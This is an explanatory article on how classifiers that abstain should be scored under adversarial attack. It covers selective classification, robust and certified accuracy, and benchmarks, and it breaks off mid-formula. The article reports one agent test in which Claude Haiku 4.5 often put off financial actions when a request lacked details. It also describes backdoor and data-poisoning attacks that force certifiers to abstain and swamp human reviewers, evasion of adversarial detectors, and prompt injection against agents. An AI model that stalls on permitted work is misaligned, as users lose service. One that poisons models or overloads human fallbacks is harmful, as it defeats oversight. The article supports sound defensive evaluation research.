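# Should abstentions count as failures in robust accuracy? Scoring classifiers that decline low-confidence inputs under attack

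## Classifiers that abstain, and why their scoring is disputed

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, the camera software in a modern car sorts pictures of road signs into a few dozen classes. Most classifiers return a class for every input, even when they have no good basis for choosing one. Others abstain when their confidence in the best class is too low, and a person or a fallback procedure takes over. Abstention is also called rejection, refusal or detection in papers, where its symbol is ⊥.

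*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the work on classifiers that abstain back to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, on when a classifier should decline to answer. The dispute over scoring arose later, when researchers began to test these classifiers against attackers, who alter inputs to cause mistakes. If an attacker alters an input and the classifier abstains, the tester has to decide whether the classifier has failed.

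### Confidence, threshold and coverage

A neural-network classifier usually ends in a step called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, with one number for each class. A sign reader might give 0.90 to "60", 0.07 to "80" and spread the rest over the other signs. It returns the class with the largest number, and that number serves as its confidence, c(x). To let the classifier abstain, the designer adds a confidence threshold τ:

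f(x) = the highest-scoring class, if c(x) ≥ τ
f(x) = ⊥, if c(x) < τ

With τ at 0.80 the reader answers "60". With τ at 0.95 it abstains on the same picture.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that this works even if the softmax numbers are not true probabilities, as long as they rank inputs so that confidence tends to be lower where the classifier is wrong. Other designs treat disagreement among several models as a sign of doubt, or train a separate model to decide what to decline. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey such designs in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* and separate two grounds for abstaining: ambiguity, where the classifier cannot reliably tell which class is right, and novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. They count inputs built to mislead a classifier as cases of novelty.

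An abstaining classifier is measured by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold τ usually lowers both. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network that classified 93.54% of the images correctly when it had to answer every time. When they set the threshold to keep selective risk under 5%, the network answered 95.96% of the test images and got 4.86% of those wrong. With a 1% limit, coverage fell to 78.56% and selective risk to 0.92%.

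Out of 1,000 images, the network makes about 65 mistakes with no threshold. With the strict threshold, it answers about 786 images and makes about 7 mistakes. The 214 or so abstentions prevent about 58 mistakes, but they also withhold about 156 correct answers. This is why nobody proposes to ignore abstentions on ordinary inputs altogether.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to handle the trade-off. A designer can fix the highest acceptable selective risk and seek the largest coverage, or fix the coverage and seek the lowest risk. Either way, the designer sets the threshold on sample data and assumes that later inputs will resemble the sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method guarantees the chosen error rate with high probability, but only for inputs drawn from the same source as the sample, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker's inputs.

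### Adversarial examples and the worst case

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of stickers on a stop sign that make an object detector report a speed-limit sign. A clean input is one that no attacker has changed.

Testers fix in advance how much an attacker may change an input. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, defined under a stated measure of distance. A common measure, L∞, is the largest change to any single number in the input. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

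Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget, including no change at all. One harmful change is enough to lose the input. Testers take the worst case because the attacker chooses the change, and an average over random changes would only describe how the classifier copes with noise. For any way of charging mistakes, the general form is:

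robust loss = average over test inputs (x, y) of [ the maximum, over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, of cost(f(x′), y) ]

Here y is the correct label, d is the distance and x′ is the altered input. For a classifier that always answers, the penalty is 0 for the correct label and 1 for a wrong one, and robust accuracy is 1 minus the loss.

Nobody can compute that maximum by trying every permitted image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at 8 steps either way each value has up to 17 settings, so the number of permitted images can run to 3,780 digits. For some classifiers, a mathematical proof can cover the whole range at once. For the rest, testers run attacks, which search for a harmful change. A successful attack proves that such a change exists for that input, but a failed attack may only have been weak, so robust accuracy measured this way can be too high but not too low.

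The remedy is to test with an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, including its abstention mechanism. To make a classifier with a threshold give a wrong answer rather than abstain, an attacker has to change the label and keep the confidence above τ. Attacks that ignore the second condition make the defence look better than it is. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten methods for detecting altered inputs and found ways to evade all of them.

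### Three outcomes and four rules

An abstaining classifier can respond to an attacked input in three ways. It can give the correct answer, give a wrong label with enough confidence to pass the threshold (an accepted wrong answer), or abstain. The formula above needs a cost for each outcome. A correct answer has cost 0 and an accepted wrong answer has cost 1, but robust accuracy was defined for classifiers that always answer, so the definition gives no value for cost(⊥, y). No convention has settled that value either. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, observed that ordinary robust classifiers had strong evaluation guidelines and shared benchmarks, and that defences based on detection lacked them.

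Researchers score abstentions under four rules. The strictest counts every abstention as an error, whether the input is clean or altered. A more lenient rule allows abstentions on altered inputs but still requires a correct answer on the clean version. A third reports the error rate only among the inputs the classifier answers. The fourth gives each abstention a penalty, which may depend on how far the attacker altered the input. The oldest result of this kind, Chow's rule, uses the penalty to set the confidence threshold below which the classifier abstains.

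Whether abstentions count as failures matters most when the attacker wants them. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested language models that return a decision instead of text, such as whether to approve a claim. Web services carry out these decisions automatically when the confidence is above a threshold and pass the rest to a person. An attacker may want the service to act on a wrong decision, or may want to push correct decisions below the threshold so that staff face a backlog of cases the service would have settled automatically. The second aim produces forced abstentions, in which the attack makes the classifier decline inputs it would have answered correctly.

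The benchmark's results show how much the failure rate depends on the scoring rule. The attacks are text edits that reviewing models checked to make sure the correct answer stayed the same, so the limit on the attacker is a judgement about meaning rather than a numerical ε. At a threshold of 0.8, the attacks caused the service to send a person 41.3% of the decisions it would otherwise have executed. Of those it still executed, 23.5% were wrong. Out of 100 such decisions, about 41 became abstentions, 14 were accepted wrong answers and 45 were still right. If abstentions stay in the total but don't count as failures, the failure rate is 14%. Leaving them out of the total gives 23.5%, and treating them as errors gives 55%. Counting each abstention as half an error gives about 34%.

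A single paper sometimes needs more than one rule for abstentions because its experiments measure different things. *Robust Privacy* (2026) studies a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and abstains when no class leads clearly enough. In the experiment that measures how large a change the defence can provably withstand, the paper reports abstentions openly, since hiding them would overstate the guarantee. In the experiments where an attacker tries to extract information through the model's answers, it makes the model return a label every time. Otherwise the attack might fail merely because the model refused to answer, which would reveal nothing about the defence itself.

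### What the extreme rules reward

If abstentions never count as errors, a classifier that never answers gets the best possible score. Laidlaw and Feizi, who favour excusing abstentions under attack, raise this objection to their own approach. They note that such a classifier has an adversarial error of 0% but is useless, because it also fails on 100% of clean inputs. Leaving abstentions out of the count does not help much. The error rate of a classifier that answers nothing is then undefined, because there are no answers to divide by, but a classifier that answers only the few easiest inputs can reach a selective risk (the error rate on answered inputs) of zero.

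For this reason the lenient rule requires correct answers on clean inputs, which, as Tramèr notes, rules out defences that reject everything. But it still allows a classifier that recognises the exact clean image and abstains on nearly all images close to it. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found that CCAT, a published method, behaves much like this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. CCAT abstained on only 1.82% of clean digits, and its robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.4 was 75.50% when abstentions on altered digits were not counted as failures. Yet for 99.30% of the test digits, it abstained on some change of 0.02 or less, which is at most a twentieth of the budget and leaves the digit perfectly legible.

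If an abstention is always penalized as heavily as an error, removing a classifier's abstention threshold cannot lower its score, on clean inputs or under attack. The classifier keeps all its earlier correct answers and gives its best guess wherever it used to abstain. Some of those guesses will usually be right, which raises the score. A designer who follows this scoring rule therefore has no reason to build in abstention, even where a wrong answer could injure someone and an abstention would take only a moment of a person's attention. Hendrickx and colleagues make the corresponding point about use without attacks, that answering almost always with low accuracy and answering rarely with high accuracy are both inadequate in practice.

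### A speed-limit sign with stickers on it

Common sense does not settle the matter, because nearly the same example has been used to argue both sides. If someone puts stickers on a "60" sign and the traffic-sign reader in a passing car abstains, Laidlaw and Feizi would count this as safe behaviour. The car can slow to a controlled stop or ask a human to take over, and either is much better than acting on a wrong reading. Chen and colleagues, who also use a "speed limit 60" sign, argue that the system may have no suitable response and will need a person to step in, so abstaining has a drawback and a test that ignores it is misleading. Their complaint is hard to dismiss if the stickers are small and any driver could still read the sign.

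Researchers testing real cars have tended to score them in line with Chen's view. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four commercial car models past signs carrying adversarial stickers. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not correctly display the sign when the driver needed it, so a blank display counted as a failure by the car. A blank display is not always strictly an abstention, because the software may never have detected a sign to classify, but the driver cannot tell the difference. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. In the other two, both involving the stop sign and the same car model, they succeeded every time. No attack worked on a speed-limit sign.

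In three of the four models in the same study, a sign seen for as little as one second stayed in the system's memory until the car had passed it, even after a wait of 60 seconds. To keep the display blank, an attacker must therefore stop the system from reading the sign throughout the approach, whereas a single false reading is enough to display a false sign. In such a car, abstaining on one video frame does almost no harm if a later frame is readable, but one accepted wrong answer can do lasting harm. Tests that score single photographs don't capture this difference.

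In other designs, an abstention can turn into a wrong answer. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) reports that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, found that one car model showed the wrong limit one time in four. The headline is about technology that regularly cannot read signs. The wrong limit and the unread sign may well be part of the same event. If a display keeps the old limit until the camera reads a new one, a missed sign leaves the driver looking at a wrong number.

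EU law allows speed-limit readers to abstain but gives them little credit for it. These readers have been mandatory in new cars in the EU since July 2024, according to IOTA's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires a special signal to the driver when, in certain listed circumstances, the system has no limit to report, and a question mark beside any limit it merely assumes. To pass the road test, however, a system must determine the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance driven, and stretches where it determines no limit cannot count towards that 90%. IOTA adds that a score based on distance can overlook performance at key moments. The regulation requires these results only for signs without significant damage, and it lists vandalism as a kind of damage, so a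 car can pass however its reader handles the sign with stickers.

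## Counting every abstention as an error

Testers who count every abstention as an error take the measure they already use for classifiers that always answer, standard robust error, and apply it unchanged:

standard robust error = E[ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

E is the average over test inputs, and 1{…} is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The correct label y is always one of the classes, so ⊥ never equals y. If the classifier abstains on even one permitted version of an input, the maximum for that input is 1 and the input counts as a failure. This amounts to setting cost(⊥, y) = 1 in the general formula for robust loss. Chen and colleagues, who credit the measure to a 2018 paper by Madry and others, write that under it "rejection is an error".

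If every abstention counts as an error, an attacker gains as much from forcing an abstention as from getting a wrong answer accepted, and forcing an abstention is usually easier. Suppose the sign reader gives "60" a score of 0.90 and its threshold τ is 0.80. The attacker must raise another sign's score from 0.07 or less to at least 0.80 to get a wrong answer accepted, but only has to lower the score for "60" to 0.79 to force an abstention.

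When τ is above one half, an attacker who can force an accepted wrong answer can also force an abstention. Softmax scores change continuously with the input. Along the straight line from the clean image to an altered one that gets an accepted wrong answer, the correct class's score falls from at least τ to at most 1 − τ, so at some point it equals one half. No other class can exceed one half there, so the classifier abstains. That point is closer to the clean image than the altered image is, so it lies within the budget (ignoring the rounding of colour values to whole steps). Among inputs that the classifier answers correctly when clean, standard robust error therefore counts exactly those on which an attacker can force an abstention, and accepted wrong answers add no further inputs to the count.

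### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition for the NIPS 2018 machine-learning conference in which some teams submitted image classifiers, others submitted attacks, and the organisers ran them against each other on small photographs from 200 classes. Under its rules, any legitimate input that a model did not classify counted as a successful adversarial example. The paper's example is an input on which the model produces an error, so the organisers may have been thinking more of crashes than of deliberate abstention. The official rules page, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, omits the example but keeps the general wording, which covers both. Similarly, if an attack failed to produce an image, the organisers substituted a plain grey one.

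The contest had no fixed perturbation budget. For each photograph, the organisers took the smallest change with which any of the five best attacks succeeded, and a model's score was the median size of these changes. If a model had abstained in a band around the boundaries between its classes, an attacker would only have had to reach the edge of the band, so the changes would have been smaller by roughly the band's width. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which presents the winning entry, similarly describes the score as the smallest change that makes a model fail to output the correct label.

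Brendel and colleagues explain why that might satisfy an attacker. In their example, an ordinary, untargeted attack stops a deployed system from recognising a stop sign, whatever it outputs instead. Researchers did not settle on this view, and another contest announced in 2018, Unrestricted Adversarial Examples, did not penalise abstentions on attacked images.

### Abstention in certified accuracy

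Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a proof guarantees the right answer at every point within a given distance of the input. Researchers who report it give no credit for abstaining on the test input, but they are less strict about abstentions on nearby inputs.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier and run it on many copies of an input, each with different random noise. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that wins most often. If that class wins a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, no change smaller than

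R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifying procedure guesses the winning class from 100 copies and then uses 100,000 more to find a figure that p almost certainly exceeds. If that figure is not above one half, the procedure abstains. An input adds to certified accuracy at distance r only if the procedure does not abstain, names the right class and finds an R of at least r. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method reached 49% at a distance of 0.5.

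The proof applies to an ideal smoothed classifier that never abstains. The procedure used in practice samples fewer noisy copies of the input and abstains when their vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make this procedure abstain at a high rate by bringing the vote near a tie, without leaving the certified distance. Certified accuracy does not measure these abstentions.

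For example, with 100 copies and a permitted error probability of 0.1%, the leading class needs at least 67 votes if it has a single rival. If σ is 0.5 and the right class wins 99% of the noisy copies of the clean image, R is 1.16, but the theorem guarantees that class a 67% share only up to a distance of 0.94. Between those two distances, the certificate still holds, but the user may well get no answer. Taking more copies narrows this gap and reduces abstention on clean photographs. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test, the procedure abstained on 12% of clean photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

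Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, make abstention an extra class with a score of its own:

score of ⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) ε ]

In this formula, j is the leading class, yᵢ is a rival's score, and each K is an upper limit on how fast a class's score can change as the input changes. The formula gives the highest score a rival could reach, relative to the leader, after any change within ε. If ⊥ has the highest score, such a change might overturn the answer, so the network abstains. In training, ⊥ is never the correct label. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 36/255 (straight-line distance), the underlying network labelled 77.0% of clean images correctly, but its certified score was 58.4%. The 18.6-point difference consists of correct answers that the network withheld, which count as failures in the certified score.

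Their definition of global robustness is looser. Two inputs within ε of each other must not receive different classes, but ⊥ is compatible with every class. An attacker can therefore move a certified input to a neighbour on which the network abstains without violating the definition. To apply the strict measure to the network as deployed, a tester can certify inputs at 2ε. If the top class's margin is wide enough for 2ε, moving the input by ε uses up at most half of it, which leaves enough for the network to answer.

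### RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, counts an attack as successful when the highest-scoring of the listed classes is not y (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). This definition makes no provision for abstention, ⊥. The ranking accepts only classifiers whose scores respond smoothly enough for attacks to follow, and which use no randomness and run no optimisation procedure while answering. None of these conditions concerns abstention. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced the standard test, AutoAttack. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, and an input counts against the classifier if any of the four succeeds.

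In May 2026, Croce and colleagues' package page for the project had the same conditions. It listed each model's accuracy on clean images and under attack but had no column for coverage. The top entry for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

How an abstaining model would score in this test depends on its design. If the threshold is a separate step after the class scores, the software takes the highest score and never applies the threshold, so the model ranks as if it always answered. If ⊥ has its own score, as in Leino and colleagues' design, the model abstains when ⊥ scores highest, and the test counts this as a successful attack because ⊥ differs from y. Abstaining can't improve a model's rank in either case.

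### Reasons to count abstentions as failures

The best argument for the rule is that testers choose a budget small enough to keep the task possible. Croce and colleagues use limits within which every image should keep its true label. If a classifier abstains on an attacked photograph of a truck, anyone looking at the photograph could still identify the truck, so the classifier has failed at a task that was possible. The argument weakens as the budget grows, because at some point people can't read the image either and abstaining becomes sensible.

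Counting every abstention as an error also keeps scores comparable. Chen and colleagues show that their more flexible measures reduce to standard robust error when a classifier never abstains. A tester can therefore compare an abstaining model's result with the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench, since both are the share of inputs on which the user gets the right answer under every attack tried. Someone who runs a service with no fallback needs that number.

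A designer also cannot raise the score by making a classifier abstain more, because removing the abstention threshold never lowers the score. According to Chen and colleagues' figures, CCAT, the digit classifier that abstains on inputs close to nearly every clean digit, has a robust accuracy of at most 0.70% under the strict rule, compared with 75.50% when abstentions on altered digits are not counted as errors.

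### Attacks that aim for an abstention

A forced abstention also denies people the service. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies systems that run a certifier on every input as it arrives. The certifier tries to prove that no change to the input within ε would alter the network's answer. When the proof fails, the system abstains and passes the input to a fallback, such as a slower program or a person.

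Their attacks plant a backdoor in the network during training. The network behaves normally until an image carries a trigger, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in one corner. The trigger makes the proof fail, whereas most backdoors produce a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. In the direct version, the attacker controls the training, as a dishonest supplier might. In the indirect version, the attacker only adds images to the training data. These images make up 1% of the data and have the trigger and random labels, so the network never learns a stable answer for images with the square.

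The direct version worked almost perfectly on handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.05, the certifier could certify 94.8% of an unattacked network's answers. For one backdoored network, it could certify none of the answers on images with the trigger, even though 98.6% of them were correct, so nearly all the answers the system withheld on those images would have been right. On images without the trigger, it could still certify 94.1% of the network's answers, so a tester would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

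For a network with ordinary training and a budget of 0.02, poisoning 1% of the data cut the provable share from 88.3% to 15.6% in the main experiment and to 3.5% in a separate run. (The abstract attributes a drop of up to 95 points to poisoning 1% of the data, but the table showing that drop is for the direct version.) On German traffic signs, with a network trained to be easy to certify and a budget of 0.005, the share fell from 83.0% to 40.8%.

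Lorenz and colleagues give a simple formula for the burden:

average cost = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. They estimate that a person needs roughly a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. If the network's time is 1 unit, the average is 51 units when the system abstains on 5% of inputs and 1,001 when it abstains on all of them. A review team with enough staff for the first case would need twenty times as many people for the second. One of their examples is an app store that scans new apps for malware and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers, where an attacker could hold up everyone's updates by swamping the reviewers. They conclude that a fallback must be able to carry the full load.

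These results support the claim that forced abstention does harm more strongly than the claim that standard robust error would reveal that harm. The trigger is a visible patch far outside the budget, and the backdoor has no effect on ordinary test images. A tester who applied the strict rule to those images would score the poisoned network almost the same as a sound one.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, November 2026) tests an attack that forces abstentions without access to training. The researchers protect a language-model agent that schedules maintenance for machines such as jet engines. A separate program estimates from sensor readings how many cycles of use an engine has left, and a monitor compares each estimate with the last k estimates it accepted. An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If an estimate departs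 too far from this pattern, the monitor abstains and a human planner takes the case. At k = 30, the monitor abstained on 2.7% of clean readings. When the researchers altered the readings to break the pattern, it abstained on 96.1% of queries at k = 30 and 98.8% at k = 5. The paper offers no defence against this attack.

If every abstention counts as an error, the monitor at k = 30 is right on at most 3.9% of attacked queries. Yet it does much of what it was designed to do. With a simpler check, which only tests whether an estimate falls in a plausible range, an attacker could trigger needless maintenance unnoticed on 52.9% of readings from healthy engines. With the monitor, a single attack on an engine with a clean history could do so on 4.6%, but this improvement does not raise the monitor's score when abstentions count as errors.

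Arunkumar and colleagues answer the worry about forced abstention by arguing that the agent sends out no wrong order and that the attack is easy to notice. Operators who see nearly every case go to a planner know that something is wrong, whereas a false maintenance decision looks like any other. An abstention rate far above normal across a whole fleet could itself serve as an alarm, though they have not tested one. This reply is good where the operators can find the attacker or manage without the system for a while. Where they can't, an obvious attack may even help the attacker. In the same paper, Arunkumar and colleagues name nuisance alarms as the reason people switch monitoring systems off, and an operator who switches this one off is left with the unprotected agent.

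How much a forced abstention costs also depends on the quality of the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues express the usefulness of the whole system as

total usefulness = (1 − a) × usefulness of the model + a × usefulness of the fallback

If the fallback is a planner that decides as well as the agent does, a forced abstention delays the decision but doesn't make it less accurate. Standard robust error in effect treats the fallback as useless. That is fair if the system has no fallback or the attacker can overwhelm it, but too harsh for a car that leaves one unreadable sign to an attentive driver.

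The most serious objection is that the rule scores a harmless abstention the same as a dangerous error. As shown earlier, when the threshold is above one half, accepted wrong answers do not affect the count for inputs that the classifier gets right when clean. A designer could eliminate all of these wrong answers, and the score would stay the same as long as an attacker could still force abstentions on those inputs. Researchers who want the score to reflect such an improvement often penalize an abstention less than an error.

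### Separate scores in tests of AI agents

Researchers who test AI agents commonly avoid the choice by reporting two numbers. Agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or online banking. The usual attack on them is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a message or document that the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a user's task with an attacker's goal. It reports how often an agent under attack completes the user's task without harmful side effects and, separately, how often the attacker achieves their goal. It also reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack.

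An agent that stops and does nothing scores badly on completing the user's task and well on resisting the attacker. For agents, the closest equivalent of standard robust error is the share of cases in which the user's task fails. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes call this the untargeted attack success rate, and they suggest reading success on the user's task as a sign of resistance to denial of service. Most of the models they tested completed 10 to 25 percentage points fewer tasks under attack than without it.

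*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) relies on AgentDojo's automatic checks, which inspect whether an email has gone out or money has moved, so no second language model has to judge the outcome. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, also checks the user's task and the attacker's goal separately. Its results show why one number can be misleading. With its default instructions, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the attacker's goal in the reported trials, but the researchers found in the records that it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. They then told the model that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification, so that inaction would be less likely to be mistaken for resistance to the attack.

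## Excusing abstentions on altered inputs but not on clean ones

A tester who wants the score to separate a harmless abstention from a dangerous error can stop charging for abstentions on altered inputs. Tramèr gives a formula for this rule:

robust error with detection = E[ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

The symbol ∉ means "is not one of". An input fails if the classifier does not answer its clean version correctly, or if some change within the budget produces an accepted wrong answer. The general formula for robust loss assigned the same loss to every abstention. Here an abstention has a loss of 1 if x′ is the clean input and 0 otherwise, so the loss depends on what the attacker did as well as on what the classifier returned.

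The condition f(x) ≠ y counts abstentions on clean inputs as errors, so a classifier that always abstains gets the worst possible score, and one that abstains on 30% of clean inputs has an error of at least 30%.

Suppose a sign classifier labels 90 of 100 clean photographs correctly, abstains on 6 and gets 4 wrong. By altering the photographs, an attacker can cause a wrong answer on 20 of the 90, and can cause an abstention but not a wrong answer on another 30. Robust error with detection is 30%, counting the 10 clean failures and the 20 wrong answers under attack. Standard robust error is 60% because it also counts the 30 forced abstentions.

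### Natural error and adversarial error

Laidlaw and Feizi measure two kinds of failure separately. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong or declines. Adversarial error is the share of inputs that get an accepted wrong answer, either unchanged or after some change within the budget. The sign reader's natural error is 10%. Its adversarial error is at least 24%, from the 20 successful attacks and the 4 clean mistakes. If an attacker can also turn 2 of the 6 clean abstentions into accepted wrong answers, adversarial error is 26%. Tramèr's single figure counts each input once if it fails on either measure, so it lies between the larger of the two rates and their sum.

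To train a classifier, Laidlaw and Feizi combine the rates into one total:

total error = natural error + λ × adversarial error

They suggest a high λ for uses where a wrong answer is dangerous and an abstention does little harm. But if λ is high enough, a classifier that never answers can score better than one that does, because its total is 1 whatever the value of λ. The sign reader's total is 0.10 + 0.26λ, which passes 1 when λ is about 3.5. A designer who sets λ at 4 would get a better total by switching the reader off. That may be the right decision for some machines, but the designer should know that it follows from the choice of λ.

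Laidlaw and Feizi also work out how the two rates move against each other in a simple design. They take a classifier that always answers and make it abstain on any input within a distance γ of a boundary between classes. Let F(r) be the share of clean inputs that lie less than r inside the correct region, with a negative distance for inputs on the wrong side. Then

natural error = F(γ)
adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ)

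A clean input gets a correct answer only if it lies more than γ inside its region. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker must move the input γ past the boundary, so only inputs that start within ε − γ of the boundary are at risk. If γ is 0, the classifier never abstains and its adversarial error can be as high as F(ε). If γ equals ε, adversarial error is at most F(0), the original classifier's error rate on clean inputs, but natural error rises to F(ε). At γ = ε/2, neither rate exceeds F(ε/2), which agrees with Tramèr's later theorem relating classifiers that can abstain at distance ε to classifiers that must answer at ε/2.

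Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, define a similar pair of rates for two-class problems and call natural error "nominal error". They average over the altered inputs an attacker actually sends, whereas Laidlaw and Feizi search for the worst one. They count abstentions only in nominal error. They explain that a classifier that abstains on a clean input is not doing its job, which is to decide, while one that abstains on an altered input has avoided an attack that could have led to a wrong decision. They add that when both rates are considered, a designer gains no one-sided advantage from having the classifier always or never abstain.

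They then prove that enlarging the region where the classifier abstains, without moving the boundary between the classes, raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error. The nominal error rises because the classifier now abstains on some clean inputs it used to answer correctly, and these abstentions count as errors. The adversarial error falls because some altered inputs that used to get wrong answers now get abstentions, which don't count as errors. Clean inputs that the classifier used to get wrong count as errors either way.

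The result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it holds for any way of choosing the region, but it doesn't determine how much adversarial error falls for a given rise in nominal error. A well-placed region might prevent many wrong answers for each correct one it withholds. For inputs described by a single number, Al Makdah and colleagues derive a condition for the best placement under a fixed limit on nominal error: every edge of the region must give the same reduction in adversarial error per unit of added nominal error. Otherwise, the designer could lower adversarial error without raising nominal error by pushing the edge with the larger reduction outwards and pulling another in. They also point out that the loss on clean inputs consists of extra abstentions, with no extra wrong answers.

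### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) applied the same principle to an attacker with no perturbation budget. It proposed a contest in which a classifier had to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers could read the classifier's code and send it any picture of a bird or a bicycle, such as a photograph, 3D rendering or composite (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*). An attack succeeded if every human judge agreed that the picture obviously showed one of the two and the classifier answered with the other. One success broke a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

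The contest's goal was a classifier that never makes a confident mistake. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that mishears the name of the person who should receive a private message. A confident mistake sends the message to a stranger, but an assistant that detects its own uncertainty can ask its owner to confirm the name first. Abstentions on the attackers' pictures therefore did not count as failures.

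Attackers had no limit on how far they could alter a picture and did not have to start from a clean one, so the organisers could not require a defence to classify the clean version correctly. Instead, they let a defence abstain on at most 20% of a private set of clean pictures and required it to classify the rest correctly. A program that recognised the pictures in that set and abstained on everything else would have been unbeatable. To prevent this, the organisers kept the set private and reserved the right to run further tests for defences fitted too closely to it.

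The full contest seems never to have started after the warm-up, which tested defences against three fixed attacks. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the warm-up results as accuracy at 80% coverage. One ordinary network got 100% of the clean pictures right but only 1.6% and 4.0% under the two attacks that make small changes to pixels. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on every test. The organisers wrote that they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full contest. A copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, a software index, dates this note to April 2020. The index lists the last change to the project's code as 17 September 2020, and the entry for *unrestricted adversarial examples* in another software directory, updated in December 2025, still shows the same date.

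The perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of how that defence would have fared. Brown and colleagues planned a second phase with live attackers because they expected many entries to fit the three known attacks and fail against others.

### Learning theory with free abstention on injected inputs

Theorists have used the same split in charges to prove guarantees against attackers with no perturbation budget. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study a classifier that learns from one source of inputs, P, and then meets test inputs from an arbitrary source, Q. A classifier that always answers cannot promise a low error rate here, because an attacker who finds one mistake can send the same input over and over. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the classifier abstain and try to keep this sum small:

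(share of inputs from P on which it abstains) + (share of inputs from Q that get an accepted wrong answer)

They put no fixed limit on abstentions on Q. If the test inputs look nothing like the training data, the classifier should decline most of them.

Their method trains a classifier, then uses the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs to search for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees on many of the test inputs. The training data give no reason to prefer either classifier, so the method abstains wherever the two differ and then repeats the search. If a spammer sends the same input a thousand times, the copies stand out in the batch, though each might go undetected on its own.

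The smallest achievable sum depends on the number of training examples, n, and on the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label with every possible pattern of yes and no. In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve √(d/n) for the sum and prove that no method can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and 100,000 examples, d/n is 0.0001 and √(d/n) is 0.01, so protection against arbitrary test inputs requires much more training data.

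Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, drop the requirement to see the test inputs in advance. Inputs arrive one at a time over T rounds. Some come from an ordinary source, and an attacker injects the others, in any number. After each round the learner sees the true label, but it never finds out which inputs the attacker injected. Its score is

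error = wrong answers on all inputs + abstentions on ordinary inputs

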